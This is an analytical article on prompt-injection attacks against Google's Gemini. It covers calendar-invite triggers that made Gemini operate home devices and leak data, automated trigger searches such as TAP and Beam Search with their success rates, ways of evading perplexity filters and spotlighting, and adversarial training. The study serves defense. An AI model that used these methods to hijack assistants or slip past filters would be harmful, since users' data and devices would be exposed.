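| Expertise | 2 (a graduate's skills) | 1 (significant expertise in AI) |
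| Opportunity | 3 (unlimited) | 3 (unlimited) |
| Inside knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the safeguards work in detail) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| Victim's part | 2 (a routine request) | 2 (a routine request) |
| Average | 15/6 = 2.5, "very likely" | 7/6 = 1.17, "unlikely" |

With the lower likelihood, none of the 14 threats rates above medium. The window, Zoom, phishing and worm attacks, along with both data thefts, fall to medium, and the rest end up low or very low.

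The researchers based the scores in the second column on their estimate of what an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Nobody built an assistant with these safeguards and attacked it. The improvement from 2.5 to 1.17 therefore follows from the assumption that a bypass would take an expert months of work and a lot of computing power. Whether that assumption is right depends on the five safeguards.

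**Context isolation** keeps each agent's working context private. Gemini already had this when the window opened.

**Chaining prevention** stops agents from launching one another, which Gemini also did already. It adds a requirement that the user confirm before a second tool runs in a single inference (one run of the model). But the user's "thanks" triggered the attack in a new inference, where opening the window took only one tool, so the confirmation might never have appeared.

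**Input and output validation** applies fixed rules, such as a dictionary of offensive words and a check for the @ sign that users type to call an agent. Simple rules take little compute, and an attacker can't persuade them to change a decision, as might be possible with a language model. But they are easy to evade. For example, the trigger that the researchers published for the Zoom attack contains no @ sign.

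**Control flow integrity** requires the user's confirmation for operations that involve outside data. One such policy would stop the assistant from launching other agents after a tool has brought outside data into the conversation. This would have blocked the window attack if the policy stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. If it lapsed at the end of the turn, the attacker could evade it by delaying the action until a later turn, as Rehberger did in 2023. The paper doesn't specify how long the policy should last.

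**A/B testing** has the assistant work out its response twice, once with the outside data and once without, and ask the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This is perhaps the cleverest of the five, because it doesn't have to recognise hostile text. Gemini answers "thanks" with a pleasantry when it hasn't read the invitation, but opens a window when it has. The drawbacks are a second run of the model and many false alarms, because the outcome often should depend on the outside data, as when someone asks Gemini to add the flight in an email to their calendar.

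The two most promising safeguards, control flow integrity and A/B testing, both end by asking the user for confirmation, as does the new part of chaining prevention. This is hard to reconcile with Nassi and colleagues' argument that an assistant's security can't rely on its users, most of whom are not security experts. For that reason, they leave another of their ideas, a countdown with a cancel button, out of the calculation. A confirmation is safer than a countdown, because the window stays shut if the user does nothing, but it doesn't help much with a user who approves everything.

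The scoring also barely reflects which safeguards apply to which attacks. All five protect against agent and app invocation, while only chaining prevention protects against tool misuse, yet both get the same 1.17. Chaining prevention may not have worked even on the researchers' own example, since Gemini deleted the calendar event in a new inference, after the user had thanked it.

On August 17, 2025, less than two weeks after the first attacks became public, SafeBreach told Google it had found a way around the company's new defenses. Its researcher describes finding the loophole by trial and error and doesn't mention using a cluster of processors. This suggests that "several months" was an optimistic estimate of how long a bypass takes. It doesn't refute the score of 1.17, because Google's defenses overlapped with the five in the paper but weren't identical to them.

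### Limits of the demonstrations

The researchers attacked Google's real products, but the victims appear to have been test accounts, since the stolen meeting titles included "test event", "classified meeting" and "secret meeting". Staging attacks this way is normal and proper in security research. The study shows what Gemini could be made to do, but not how often this would happen to someone with a full calendar, a long conversation and their own way of phrasing requests.

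More seriously, the paper reports no success rates. It provides a trigger and a video for each demonstration, but not the number of attempts needed to get the video. A language model can respond differently to the same text each time, so an attack that works one time in twenty can produce as good a video as one that always works. The published triggers also contain errors. The one for the lights tells Gemini to open the window, evidently a copying mistake, so readers who want to check that attack have only the video.

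An alert victim might have noticed some of the attacks. In the app attacks, Gemini's answer about the day's events included the planted text, and a calendar title several lines long looks strange wherever it appears. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* cites SafeBreach as saying that the calendar displays only five events until the user clicks "Show more". An attacker who sends six invitations may therefore be able to put the trigger in the hidden one, which Gemini would still read.

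The invitation also has to reach the calendar. According to Google's help page *Manage invitations in Calendar*, users can have Google Calendar add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. Known senders are people in the user's contacts or organisation, and anyone the user has interacted with before. Google introduced the known-senders setting in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) as a defense against spam.

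Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default setting, which they believed was permissive. They also noted that Google gives users a reason to avoid the middle setting by warning that it may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. The default now seems stricter than the researchers assumed. According to *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a page that the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, Google Calendar by default adds events automatically only if the user has interacted with the sender before.

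A stricter default makes the attack harder for a stranger, but it doesn't protect against a boss, spouse or former friend. A stranger can also try to become a known sender by first getting a reply to a harmless message. Google still emails the user an invitation even when the event stays off the calendar. The researchers triggered both the Zoom attack and the theft of an email subject through Gmail, so keeping malicious events off the calendar blocks only one route of attack.

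Despite these gaps, the basic finding is solid. The publicly available version of Gemini read a title written by someone else and operated a device in response. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the work "really good research on practical attacks" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025).

### Google's response

On February 22, 2025, Nassi and colleagues sent a detailed report with videos to Google's bug bounty program. They also asked several Google employees to pass the matter on. Google asked the researchers to keep the findings private for 90 days while it worked on fixes. They agreed, answered Google's questions and met its staff online. The 90 days would have ended in late May, but the attacks became public only in August, at the Black Hat security conference. The researchers presented them again on August 10 at DEF CON, another security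 conference.

In June, Google published a general description of its defenses against prompt injection. Tom's Hardware notes that it is unclear when between February and June the protections arrived. In its statement about the study, Google says only that it had deployed the protections to all users before the disclosure.

That statement describes three sets of changes. Gemini now asks for confirmation before more types of sensitive operations, including controlling devices and acting across applications. It is also stricter about suspicious web addresses. Google improved its detection of injected instructions, partly with a classifier, a separate model that filters out malicious content. The confirmations are most relevant to the window and boiler attacks, because Gemini now asks the user before operating the device instead of acting when the user says "thanks". The deletion attack should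 also trigger a confirmation, since Google gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an operation that may require one.

Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that Google had fixed the specific flaws. Google was less clear about what those flaws were. In its statement, it thanked the researchers for helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack" and referred to fixing the issues, but also called their scenarios "theoretical".

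"Theoretical" is the wrong word for attacks that ran on Google's production systems and that Google had on video. Google may have meant that it knew of no criminal use of them, which would have been worth stating, but it didn't say so. "Novel" is also generous to Google. The combination with Google Home was new, but in November 2023, some 15 months before Nassi and colleagues sent their report, Rehberger had told the company about the delay that made it work.

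Google tested its fixes against the original triggers and scenarios, along with numerous variations, and says the tests confirmed that the defenses were robust against the reported attacks. SafeBreach's later results support this claim for the old method. When its researcher tried that method again, with an instruction to open the window whenever the user replied "yes" or "thanks", Gemini refused every time. SafeBreach doesn't give the number of attempts, and Google published no success rates from before or after the changes.

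## How Google attacked Gemini 2.0 to measure its weakness

The calendar attacks showed that a stranger's text could control Gemini, but nobody published how often they worked. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the success rate of a simpler attack on Gemini 2.0, the theft of a secret from a conversation, with 500 test cases per scenario. They used automated searches to find triggers, which are slow to write by hand, as Rehberger found with Bard. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the next generation of models, calls the manual method inefficient for the same reason.

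### One trigger for every conversation

In the email version of the test, a user has told the model something private, such as a passport number, and then asks it to summarise their latest email, which the attacker wrote. The model can retrieve and send emails. The attack succeeds if the model emails the private information to the attacker instead of just summarising the message.

The attacker has to write the email without seeing the conversation. The objective therefore covers all the conversations the email might meet, and amounts to this:

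```
t* = argmax over t of E(h,s) [ P( M(h, q, t) = send(a, s) ) ]
```

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *s* is the secret in it, *q* is the user's request and *t* is the trigger. *M* is the model, and send(*a*, *s*) is a tool call that sends the secret to the attacker's address *a*. *E* is an average over conversations and secrets. The attacker wants the single trigger that is most likely, on average, to steal a secret they don't know from a conversation they can't see.

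Because the score is an average, a trigger that works only on people planning a trip to Spain scores low. The trigger also can't contain the passport number, so it has to describe what the attacker wants. The model must then find the number in the conversation and copy it into the right part of the call. Google considers this harder than getting a model to misbehave in some general way. Many different outputs would satisfy someone trying to make a chatbot write an insulting poem, for example, but this attack succeeds only if the model sends the exact passport number.

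But a trigger that meets this objective is also more useful to the attacker, who can send the same text to anyone. Shi and colleagues found that a highly successful trigger cost less than $10 to produce, or less than a cent per person if the attacker sends it to a thousand people.

### How the searches find a trigger

Google described the test and three of the four attack methods in an earlier post, *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. All three methods work by trial and error, but they differ in how they generate the next trigger and in what information they need from the model.

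Two of them, Actor-Critic and Beam Search, need the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular tool call gives the probability that the model will write that call. Suppose a new wording raises the chance of a theft from one in a million to one in a thousand. The theft will still almost always fail, so an attacker who sees only the model's replies would notice no difference. With the probabilities, the attacker can see that the new wording is a thousand times better and build on it.

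**Actor-Critic** uses a second language model, controlled by the attacker, to write the triggers. The search tests each one against Gemini and scores it by the probability that the theft succeeds. The attacker's model uses the score to write a new version, and this repeats until the search finds a trigger that works across conversations. The triggers are in ordinary language and become more persuasive with each round.

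**Beam Search** starts with a blunt request for Gemini to email the user's private information to the attacker. If Gemini doesn't comply, the search adds random tokens to the end of the request and measures the probability of success again. It keeps the tokens if the probability went up, removes them if it didn't, and repeats the process. The finished trigger is the original request followed by tokens that look like gibberish to a person.

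**Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** needs only the text that the model produces. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, designed it for jailbreaks and reported that it succeeded for more than 80% of the harmful requests they tried on models including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A round of the search goes like this:

1. An attacker's model writes several variations on a candidate prompt.
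2. The search discards the variations that look unlikely to work, before the target model sees them. This is the first pruning, and it saves queries.
3. The target model answers the remaining prompts, and an evaluator scores the answers.
4. The search keeps the best prompts as starting points for the next round.

Google adapted TAP to find triggers that cause data theft instead of forbidden content. The triggers use creative scenarios such as role-playing. TAP explores several ideas at once, so one bad idea doesn't end the search.

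**Linear Generation**, the fourth method Shi and colleagues used, generates triggers in a single sequence, without TAP's branching.

A person attacking the Gemini app sees its replies but not the probabilities behind them, so they could run TAP more easily than Actor-Critic or Beam Search. Google can see everything about its own model and has good reason to use that access in its tests, because an attacker might get similar information some other way or obtain a trigger that someone with more access had already optimised.

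### What happened to the undefended model

The secrets were passport numbers, US social security numbers and password-reset tokens, codes that let anyone who has them set a new password. None belonged to real people. Google had Gemini write conversations in which a user mentions such information to an assistant. The tests covered both email and calendar tools. In the calendar tests, the secret leaves through a shared event.

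Google tested the finished trigger on 500 cases, with conversations that were not part of the search. A search can find a trigger that works only on the examples it was optimised on, so testing on new conversations shows whether the trigger works more widely.

In every setting, at least one of the four attack methods stole the secret more than 70% of the time. TAP's success rate was close to 100% in most settings. The main exception was an email test with reset tokens, where it was 12.4%.

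Another method passed 70% in the same setting where TAP scored 12.4%, so Gemini could clearly be persuaded to copy a reset token into an email. TAP had not found wording that worked as well. If it had been Google's only attack, its score would have looked like evidence that Gemini protects reset tokens fairly well. A low score from one attack method is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when that method has done extremely well elsewhere.

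*Gemini 2.5* compares three of the attacks across models, using the email test with passport numbers. It reports the results for Gemini 2.0 and the change from Gemini 1.5, so the Gemini 1.5 results can be calculated.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% |

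The first two rows support Google's conclusion that Gemini 2.0 is becoming more resilient to some kinds of attack. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and the best attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the best attack on its predecessor. TAP, which worked better against the newer model, is the only one of the three attacks that doesn't need probabilities.

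Google attributes both TAP's gain and Flash-Lite's lower rates under Actor-Critic and TAP to ability, reasoning that a more capable model is also better at following a trigger. Beam Search's results fit this explanation too, though Google doesn't say so. Its blunt request takes little understanding to follow, and it was the only attack that worked better against Flash-Lite than against Flash.

Small differences in the table mean little because, with 500 test cases, a success rate near 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Actor-Critic and Beam Search were therefore about equally successful against Gemini 2.0 Flash. This margin accounts only for the choice of test conversations. Running the same search again could produce a better or worse trigger, and TAP's failure with reset tokens suggests that variation between runs can affect the success rate far more.

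### Defenses added to the prompt

Shi and colleagues then tested eight defenses that a developer can add without retraining the model. Some came from other researchers and some from Google. Most either change the model's prompt or check its input or output.

The simplest defense, Warning, adds a note to the prompt that retrieved content may contain malicious instructions and that the model shouldn't follow them. In-context learning adds examples of injections and the right way to respond to them. Both add little overhead because they only make the prompt longer, but the attacker can still rewrite the trigger until it works.

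Spotlighting marks text to show where it came from, for example by putting a special symbol between the words of a retrieved email. Marks throughout the text are harder for an attacker to imitate than ordinary delimiters, which appear only at the start and end of the email. But marking a sentence as email text doesn't determine whether the assistant should act on it. Users often want the assistant to use what an email says, and an attacker can write a trigger that presents the theft as a necessary part of summarising the message.

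Static tests can overstate how well this kind of defense works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Spotlighting and a similar defense. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Those tests used a different set of simulated tasks, so the figures don't carry over to Gemini.

Paraphrasing has a model rewrite the retrieved text before the assistant reads it. This should work well against Beam Search, whose random tokens work only in their exact form. But if the trigger is in ordinary language, a faithful paraphrase preserves the attacker's instruction, and an inaccurate one may give the user a wrong summary of a genuine email. Paraphrasing also requires running a model over every retrieved message and is poorly suited to requests that depend on exact wording, such as finding a booking reference.

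### Defenses that check the text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of *N* tokens, perplexity is:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )
```

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Random tokens are much less probable, so they raise the perplexity, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

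An attacker can get past a perplexity filter by adding ordinary text. For example, a hypothetical trigger with 60 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, and 20 random ones, each with a probability of one in 10,000, has a perplexity of about 56, so a threshold of 30 would catch it. If the attacker puts the same 20 random tokens in an email of 1,000 tokens, the perplexity falls to about 11.5, barely higher than that of a normal email. A developer could check short stretches of text separately, but that would raise more false alarms over tracking numbers, product codes and pasted web addresses. Either check would have little effect on triggers from TAP or Actor-Critic, which are written in ordinary language.

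A classifier, unlike a perplexity filter, can catch a fluent trigger. But it learns from examples, so an attacker can look for wordings unlike those in its training examples. It must also very rarely flag harmless messages. If it wrongly flags one message in a hundred, someone who receives 50 emails a day will lose one about every two days.

In self-reflection, the model checks for signs of manipulation itself. It can interpret more than a simple filter can, and this method doesn't require training another model. But because the same model makes the original mistake and checks for it, a trigger that gets Gemini to send the email may also get it to judge that sending the email was fine. An attacker can optimise the trigger to do both.

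### Static and adaptive results

For the static tests, Shi and colleagues reused triggers that their searches had found against the undefended model. For the adaptive tests, they reran the searches with the defense in place. According to Google DeepMind's summary of the research, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), the defenses significantly reduced the success of static attacks. Spotlighting and self-reflection were among the defenses that worked against static attacks, but both became much less effective when the attacks adapted to them.

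The adaptive attacks had a higher success rate than the static attack in 15 of 24 comparisons, the same rate in one and a lower rate in eight.

An attacker who knows about a defense can still send the old trigger, so the lower rates in those eight results mean only that the search failed to find a new trigger as good.

This can happen when a defense deprives the search of useful feedback. If a filter blocks every early candidate, near misses and hopeless attempts get the same result, so the search has no basis for choosing which to improve. Paraphrasing can make the feedback noisy, because the same trigger may reach the model in different words each time. The searches also have limited budgets and involve some luck, so a second run may simply do worse than the first.

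A defense that makes it harder to search for a working trigger has some value, but this protection disappears once anyone finds one, because others can copy it. It is sensible to score a defense by the higher of its static and adaptive attack success rates, though even that is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Nasr and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing defenses with general-purpose attacks such as TAP on small budgets, because a stronger search might succeed where those attacks failed.

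Adaptive attacks did better in 15 comparisons, which is strong evidence that those defenses are weaker than they look. The other nine comparisons are only weak evidence that a defense is strong. Google also used the searches to produce examples for training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions.

### Limits of the tests

The tests used Flash models, the smaller and cheaper ones in the Gemini range. It would be a mistake to assume that a larger model does better. The figures in *Gemini 2.5* imply that all three attacks were more successful against Gemini 1.5 Pro than against 1.5 Flash:

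| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 87.8% |

This comparison covers only one older generation of models and one kind of secret, but it suggests that results for Flash could understate how vulnerable a Pro model is.

The attack also needed only one tool call beyond what the user had asked for, because the secret was already in the conversation and the model only had to send it. Most people rarely mention their passport number to an assistant. A trigger that told the model to search the inbox for the number and then send it would put many more users at risk, but it would also give the model more chances to refuse or make a mistake. The tests don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

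All the triggers were text, but Gemini also accepts images and other media. Rehberger had put working instructions in an image as early as 2023, and a text-based defense such as a perplexity filter might not detect instructions placed there.

Shi and colleagues attacked the model without the safeguards that surround it in Google's products. The 98.4% for TAP is therefore the share of attacks those safeguards would have to stop if the hostile email reached a model that hadn't been trained to resist such attacks, rather than the risk to a Gemini user.

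## Adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 and what it achieved

The defenses that Google tested on Gemini 2.0 left the model itself unchanged. For Gemini 2.5, Google also used adversarial training, which trains the model on successful attacks paired with the behavior it should have shown. Google DeepMind calls this "model hardening" and, in May 2025, described Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family to date.

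### How Google made the training examples

Each training example needs a conversation to attack, a trigger that works and a reply showing what the model should have done instead. Shi and colleagues produced these in three steps:

1. They generated a varied set of conversations between users and an assistant that could use email tools.
2. They ran their automated attacks on these conversations and collected thousands of successful triggers.
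3. They had the model answer the same hostile conversations with the Warning defense in place, the note telling it not to follow instructions in retrieved content. They then filtered the replies to keep the safe ones.

The filtering matters because the warning doesn't always work. If a reply that sent off the user's passport number had stayed in the data, Google would have been training Gemini to carry out the theft.

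Google DeepMind says it trained Gemini to ignore planted instructions and carry on with the user's original request. Suppose a user mentions their passport number while planning a trip, then asks for a summary of their latest email, a dinner invitation containing a planted instruction to leak the number. Gemini should summarize the invitation. Refusing would also protect the passport number, but it would let anyone stop the assistant from working by sending it a suspicious email.

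The training itself had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the example replies. With *h* for the conversation, *q* for the user's request and *t* for the trigger, as before, and *y* for the safe reply, the standard form of the quantity that this kind of training reduces is:

```
loss = −Σ log p( y_i | h, q, t, y_1 … y_(i−1) )
```

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the safe reply, given everything before it. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so making the dinner summary more likely makes the theft less likely.

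The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike fine-tuning, which only shows the model good replies, reinforcement learning can also correct mistakes the model makes when it has no example to copy.

Both stages are meant to make the model behave as it does with the warning even when the warning is missing. That would be useful to Google because many developers write their own prompts for Gemini. Google can't make them all include a warning, but its training affects every application that uses the model.

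### Success rates before and after

Shi and colleagues kept calendar tools out of the training data to test whether the training generalized. A model might learn only to recognize emails containing requests to forward passport numbers, or it might learn the more general rule that it shouldn't follow instructions in retrieved text. The calendar test helps to distinguish between these possibilities.

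| Test | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tools in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email (tools in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email (tools in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
| Calendar (tools held out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar (tools held out) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
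| Calendar (tools held out) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |
| Mean of the six | | 89.4% | 42.1% | 47.2 |

Every attack was less successful against Gemini 2.5, and Beam Search almost stopped working. Beam Search opens with a blunt request that a model trained on thousands of attacks probably recognises easily, which makes it much harder for the random tokens that follow to make the attack work. Its 0% success rate on the calendar test means the search found no working trigger, but a longer search might have found one.

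TAP and Actor-Critic, which write triggers in ordinary language, lost much less of their effectiveness. Their average success rate across the two tests fell from 90.7% to 62.2%.

The average attack success rate fell by almost the same amount on email (47.4 points) and the calendar (47.1 points), but the training didn't fully carry over to tools the model hadn't practised on. TAP's success rate fell by nearly half on email and barely moved on the calendar, where it still stole the secret in 473 of 500 cases.

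It isn't clear why. Actor-Critic's success rate fell more on the calendar test than on email, which counts against the explanation that Gemini learned to recognise email theft but not the calendar version. TAP may have found an unusually good trigger for the calendar test. An attacker could also find one by luck, and would need only one because they could send the same trigger to everybody.

The calendar result is also a better guide than the email result to how Gemini will handle attacks through a new tool. Like the calendar, a new tool won't have been covered in adversarial training unless Google creates examples for it.

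### What the 47% means

Shi and colleagues report that the training reduced the attack success rate by an average of 47%. A reader would normally take this to mean that nearly half of the successful attacks stopped working. But the six rows in the table fall by a mean of 47.2 percentage points, which is a different quantity:

```
mean before  = (99.8 + 66.2 + 74.8 + 100 + 96.8 + 98.6) / 6 = 89.4
mean after   = (53.6 + 40.8 + 4.2 + 94.6 + 59.6 + 0) / 6    = 42.1
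fall         = 89.4 − 42.1 = 47.2 percentage points (before rounding)
relative fall = 47.2 / 89.4 = 53%
```

The 47% is almost certainly a drop in percentage points, although it is written with a percent sign. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, uses the percent sign the same way in its own comparisons. If the figure is read in the usual way, as a relative reduction, it understates the average improvement, because the mean success rate fell by about 53% of its starting value.

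The average is a poor guide to safety because it describes an attacker who picks one of the three methods at random and sticks with it. About 60% of the total improvement comes from the two Beam Search rows, and an attacker who saw Beam Search fail would use another method. The success rate of the best attack fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on email and from 100% to 94.6% on the calendar. Both of the lower figures come from TAP, the attack that an outsider could most easily run.

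### The larger model was easier to attack

The model in the table appears to be Gemini 2.5 Flash, because *Gemini 2.5* gives identical email figures for Flash. The paper also gives figures for the larger 2.5 Pro, again for passport numbers stolen by email.

| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 53.6% | 30.8% |

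Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best attack on 2.5 Pro succeeded 63.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the best attack on 1.5 Pro. But 2.5 Pro was still less resilient overall than Flash, which Google takes as a sign that greater model ability still limits how well its defenses can work.

That explanation fits the individual results badly. Google had attributed TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 to that model's greater ability, but here TAP did much worse against the more capable model. Beam Search, the crudest of the three attacks, was the most successful against Pro, working almost two times in three, even though the same type of training had nearly eliminated it on Flash. Ability may play some part, but something else must explain that difference.

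The two sources also disagree slightly about Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues report a 74.8% success rate for Beam Search on email, while *Gemini 2.5* reports 67.2%. The gap probably comes from separate runs of the search, but variation between runs could not explain the much larger fall from 74.8% to 4.2%.

Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many ways besides the adversarial training, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the training. Google credits the training for the improvement, and its effect may be even larger than the figures suggest. If more capable models are easier to attack, Gemini 2.5 would have been more vulnerable than 2.0 without the training.

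### Old triggers and new ones

Shi and colleagues also ran a static test, using a fixed set of 1,799 attack prompts. The success rate fell from 92% before adversarial training to 18% afterwards, a reduction of about four-fifths.

This helps because many attackers will copy published triggers, and Gemini 2.5 resists most of the old ones. But a new search could still produce a trigger that worked 94.6% of the time on the calendar test. Adapting an attack clearly makes it more effective, though the gap between 18% and 94.6% doesn't show precisely how much, because the two tests use different prompts.

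Even the adaptive tests somewhat favored the trained model, because Google tested Gemini 2.5 with the same attack methods it had used to make the training data. The triggers in the tests were new, but they came from the same search methods and shared their patterns, such as TAP's frequent use of role-playing. The results therefore show how well Gemini resists new examples of attacks it was trained against, but are much weaker evidence of how well it would resist a person with an original idea or a search that works on a different principle.

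The training was also narrow, since Google DeepMind describes the training attacks as targeting sensitive information. Some injections don't steal information, such as a calendar title that makes Gemini open a window or an email that makes it add a false security warning to a summary. Gemini may have learned to resist these too, but a fall in the rate of stolen passport numbers doesn't show that it did.

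### Adding the warning to the trained model

The Warning defense, which adds a note to the prompt, still helped after the training. With the note, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% of the time against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. The training and the warning therefore each add some protection that the other doesn't.

The 10.8% is perhaps the more surprising figure. Gemini 2.0 had no adversarial training against these attacks, yet with a short warning in its prompt it had a lower attack success rate than Gemini 2.5 had against TAP or Actor-Critic without the warning. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on replies written under that same warning. If the model had fully learned from those replies, adding the warning again should have made little difference, but it still helped, so the model evidently learned only part of the behavior.

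Shi and colleagues caution that putting the warning in front of every email may not suit a real product. One difficulty is that people often want an assistant to act on the instructions in a message. A user might say "do what Anna asks in her last email" or "follow the steps in this document", and a model that takes a blanket warning literally will refuse or do only part of the task. The email test can't reveal this problem because the user only ever wants a summary, which a model can write while ignoring every instruction in the emails.

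A product's prompt is also much longer than a test prompt because it has to describe dozens of tools and set rules for many situations. A sentence that strongly affects the model's behavior in a short prompt may have less effect there. Google uses a related idea in Gemini, which it calls "security thought reinforcement", but as one of several layers of defense added to the trained model.

### Whether the training made Gemini less useful

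The attack success rate doesn't measure whether a defense makes the model less useful. A model that never sends email would score a perfect 0% on the email test but be worthless as an email assistant. Refusing to summarise the message also counts as a successful defense.

Google DeepMind says the training lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting performance on normal tasks. As evidence of normal performance, Shi and colleagues cite Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer from two unnamed models.

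That score shows that Gemini 2.5 was a good general chatbot, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the adversarial training because it also reflects Google's other improvements to the model. A more useful test would compare Gemini 2.5 with an otherwise identical version that skipped this training. If the training had lowered the LMArena score by 30 points, Gemini 2.5 would win about 46% of votes against that version instead of 50%. Gains from Google's other work could easily offset a loss of that size.

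LMArena is also a poor test for the likely damage from this training, which is in how Gemini treats requests that arrive inside somebody else's text. LMArena's voters mostly judge answers to questions they typed themselves. An assistant that failed to carry out one legitimate email request in twenty would annoy its users, but its LMArena score might not change.

*Gemini 2.5* provides further evidence from automated tests for unhelpful responses, which found helpfulness violations in 8.1% of cases for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.6% for 2.5 Flash and 6.1% for 2.5 Pro. This decline makes a large general loss of usefulness unlikely. But Google had also set out to make Gemini 2.5 refuse fewer harmless requests, because the 2.0 models refused too many. The figures combine the effects of that effort and the adversarial training, so the adversarial training could have reduced helpfulness somewhat even though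 the overall violation rate fell.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more readily when they come from the user and to disregard them when they come from an attacker's email. These goals are in tension. A model that learns to distinguish the two sources well becomes both more useful and more secure, while one that learns this badly has to trade some usefulness for security or the reverse.

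A better test would have users ask Gemini to handle real requests in harmless emails, and compare how often it does so correctly with and without the adversarial training. The testers could then report how many legitimate tasks the defense disrupted alongside the number of thefts. Until someone publishes such a result, "no significant loss" is a reasonable guess for ordinary chat but an open question for the email and calendar work where the defense operates.

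### What Google has published about later models

Google still says its models are becoming more resistant, but it has become less willing to give figures. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), the November 2025 announcement, calls Gemini 3 Google's "most secure model yet" and mentions "increased resistance to prompt injections", but gives no attack success rate and doesn't describe a test. It names outside companies that assessed the model, but doesn't say whether any of them tried prompt injection.

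The more technical documents don't supply the missing information. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in four areas: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, AI research, and harmful manipulation. It also has an exploratory section on models that act against their developers' intentions. Prompt injection isn't among these topics. The cybersecurity section measures how much Gemini could help somebody attack a computer system, rather than Gemini's own vulnerability to attack.

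Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) has a table of safety results for harmful content, tone and unjustified refusals, but not for prompt injection. The unjustified refusals result covers borderline prompts from users, so it doesn't measure how often the model ignores legitimate requests in an email.

In 2026 VentureBeat compared what four AI companies had disclosed about prompt injection and found no published attack success rate for the Gemini 3 models. Anthropic had reported that attackers hijacked its Claude Opus 4.8 model in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI had given a single score for resistance to known attacks. Without a figure for Gemini 3, the comparison can't show whether Gemini is more or less safe than Claude.

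Google's failure to publish comparable results for Gemini 3 is harder to excuse because it already had the attacks, conversations and scoring method it had used to publish results for three generations of Gemini. Running the same tests on Gemini 3 would have shown whether the training had kept up with the model's growing abilities. Google may well have done this privately. The outside evidence is less reassuring than Google's announcement. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for models including Gemini 3 Pro in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

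Google has also extended adversarial training to computer use. Gemini 3.5 Flash can operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to click, which exposes it to any hostile text on the pages it visits. Google's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* says the model received "targeted adversarial training" for this work. That is a sensible response to the calendar result, where Gemini 2.5 did badly against TAP with tools missing from its training. But The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* notes that Google hasn't published research or test results to support the claim, so there is no way to tell whether the targeted training worked better than the original.

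Google supplements adversarial training for computer use with two optional safeguards for businesses, one that asks the user before a sensitive action and another that stops the task when it detects an injection. The sample code for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Uso do computador*, the Portuguese edition of Google's developer guide, turns on injection detection with a separate setting.

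## The filters, link rules and confirmations around Gemini

Even after adversarial training, the best automated attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash stole the secret in more than half of the email tests. Google therefore also uses defense in depth, several independent safeguards so that one failure is not enough for an attack to succeed. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers Google added around the model in the Gemini app and in Workspace.

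An invented email helps show what each layer does. The attacker poses as the victim's electricity company and ends the email with white text instructing Gemini to copy the subjects of recent emails into a web address, display that address as an image or a link, and delete Friday's meetings. The victim then asks Gemini to summarise their unread mail.

### The five layers of June 2025

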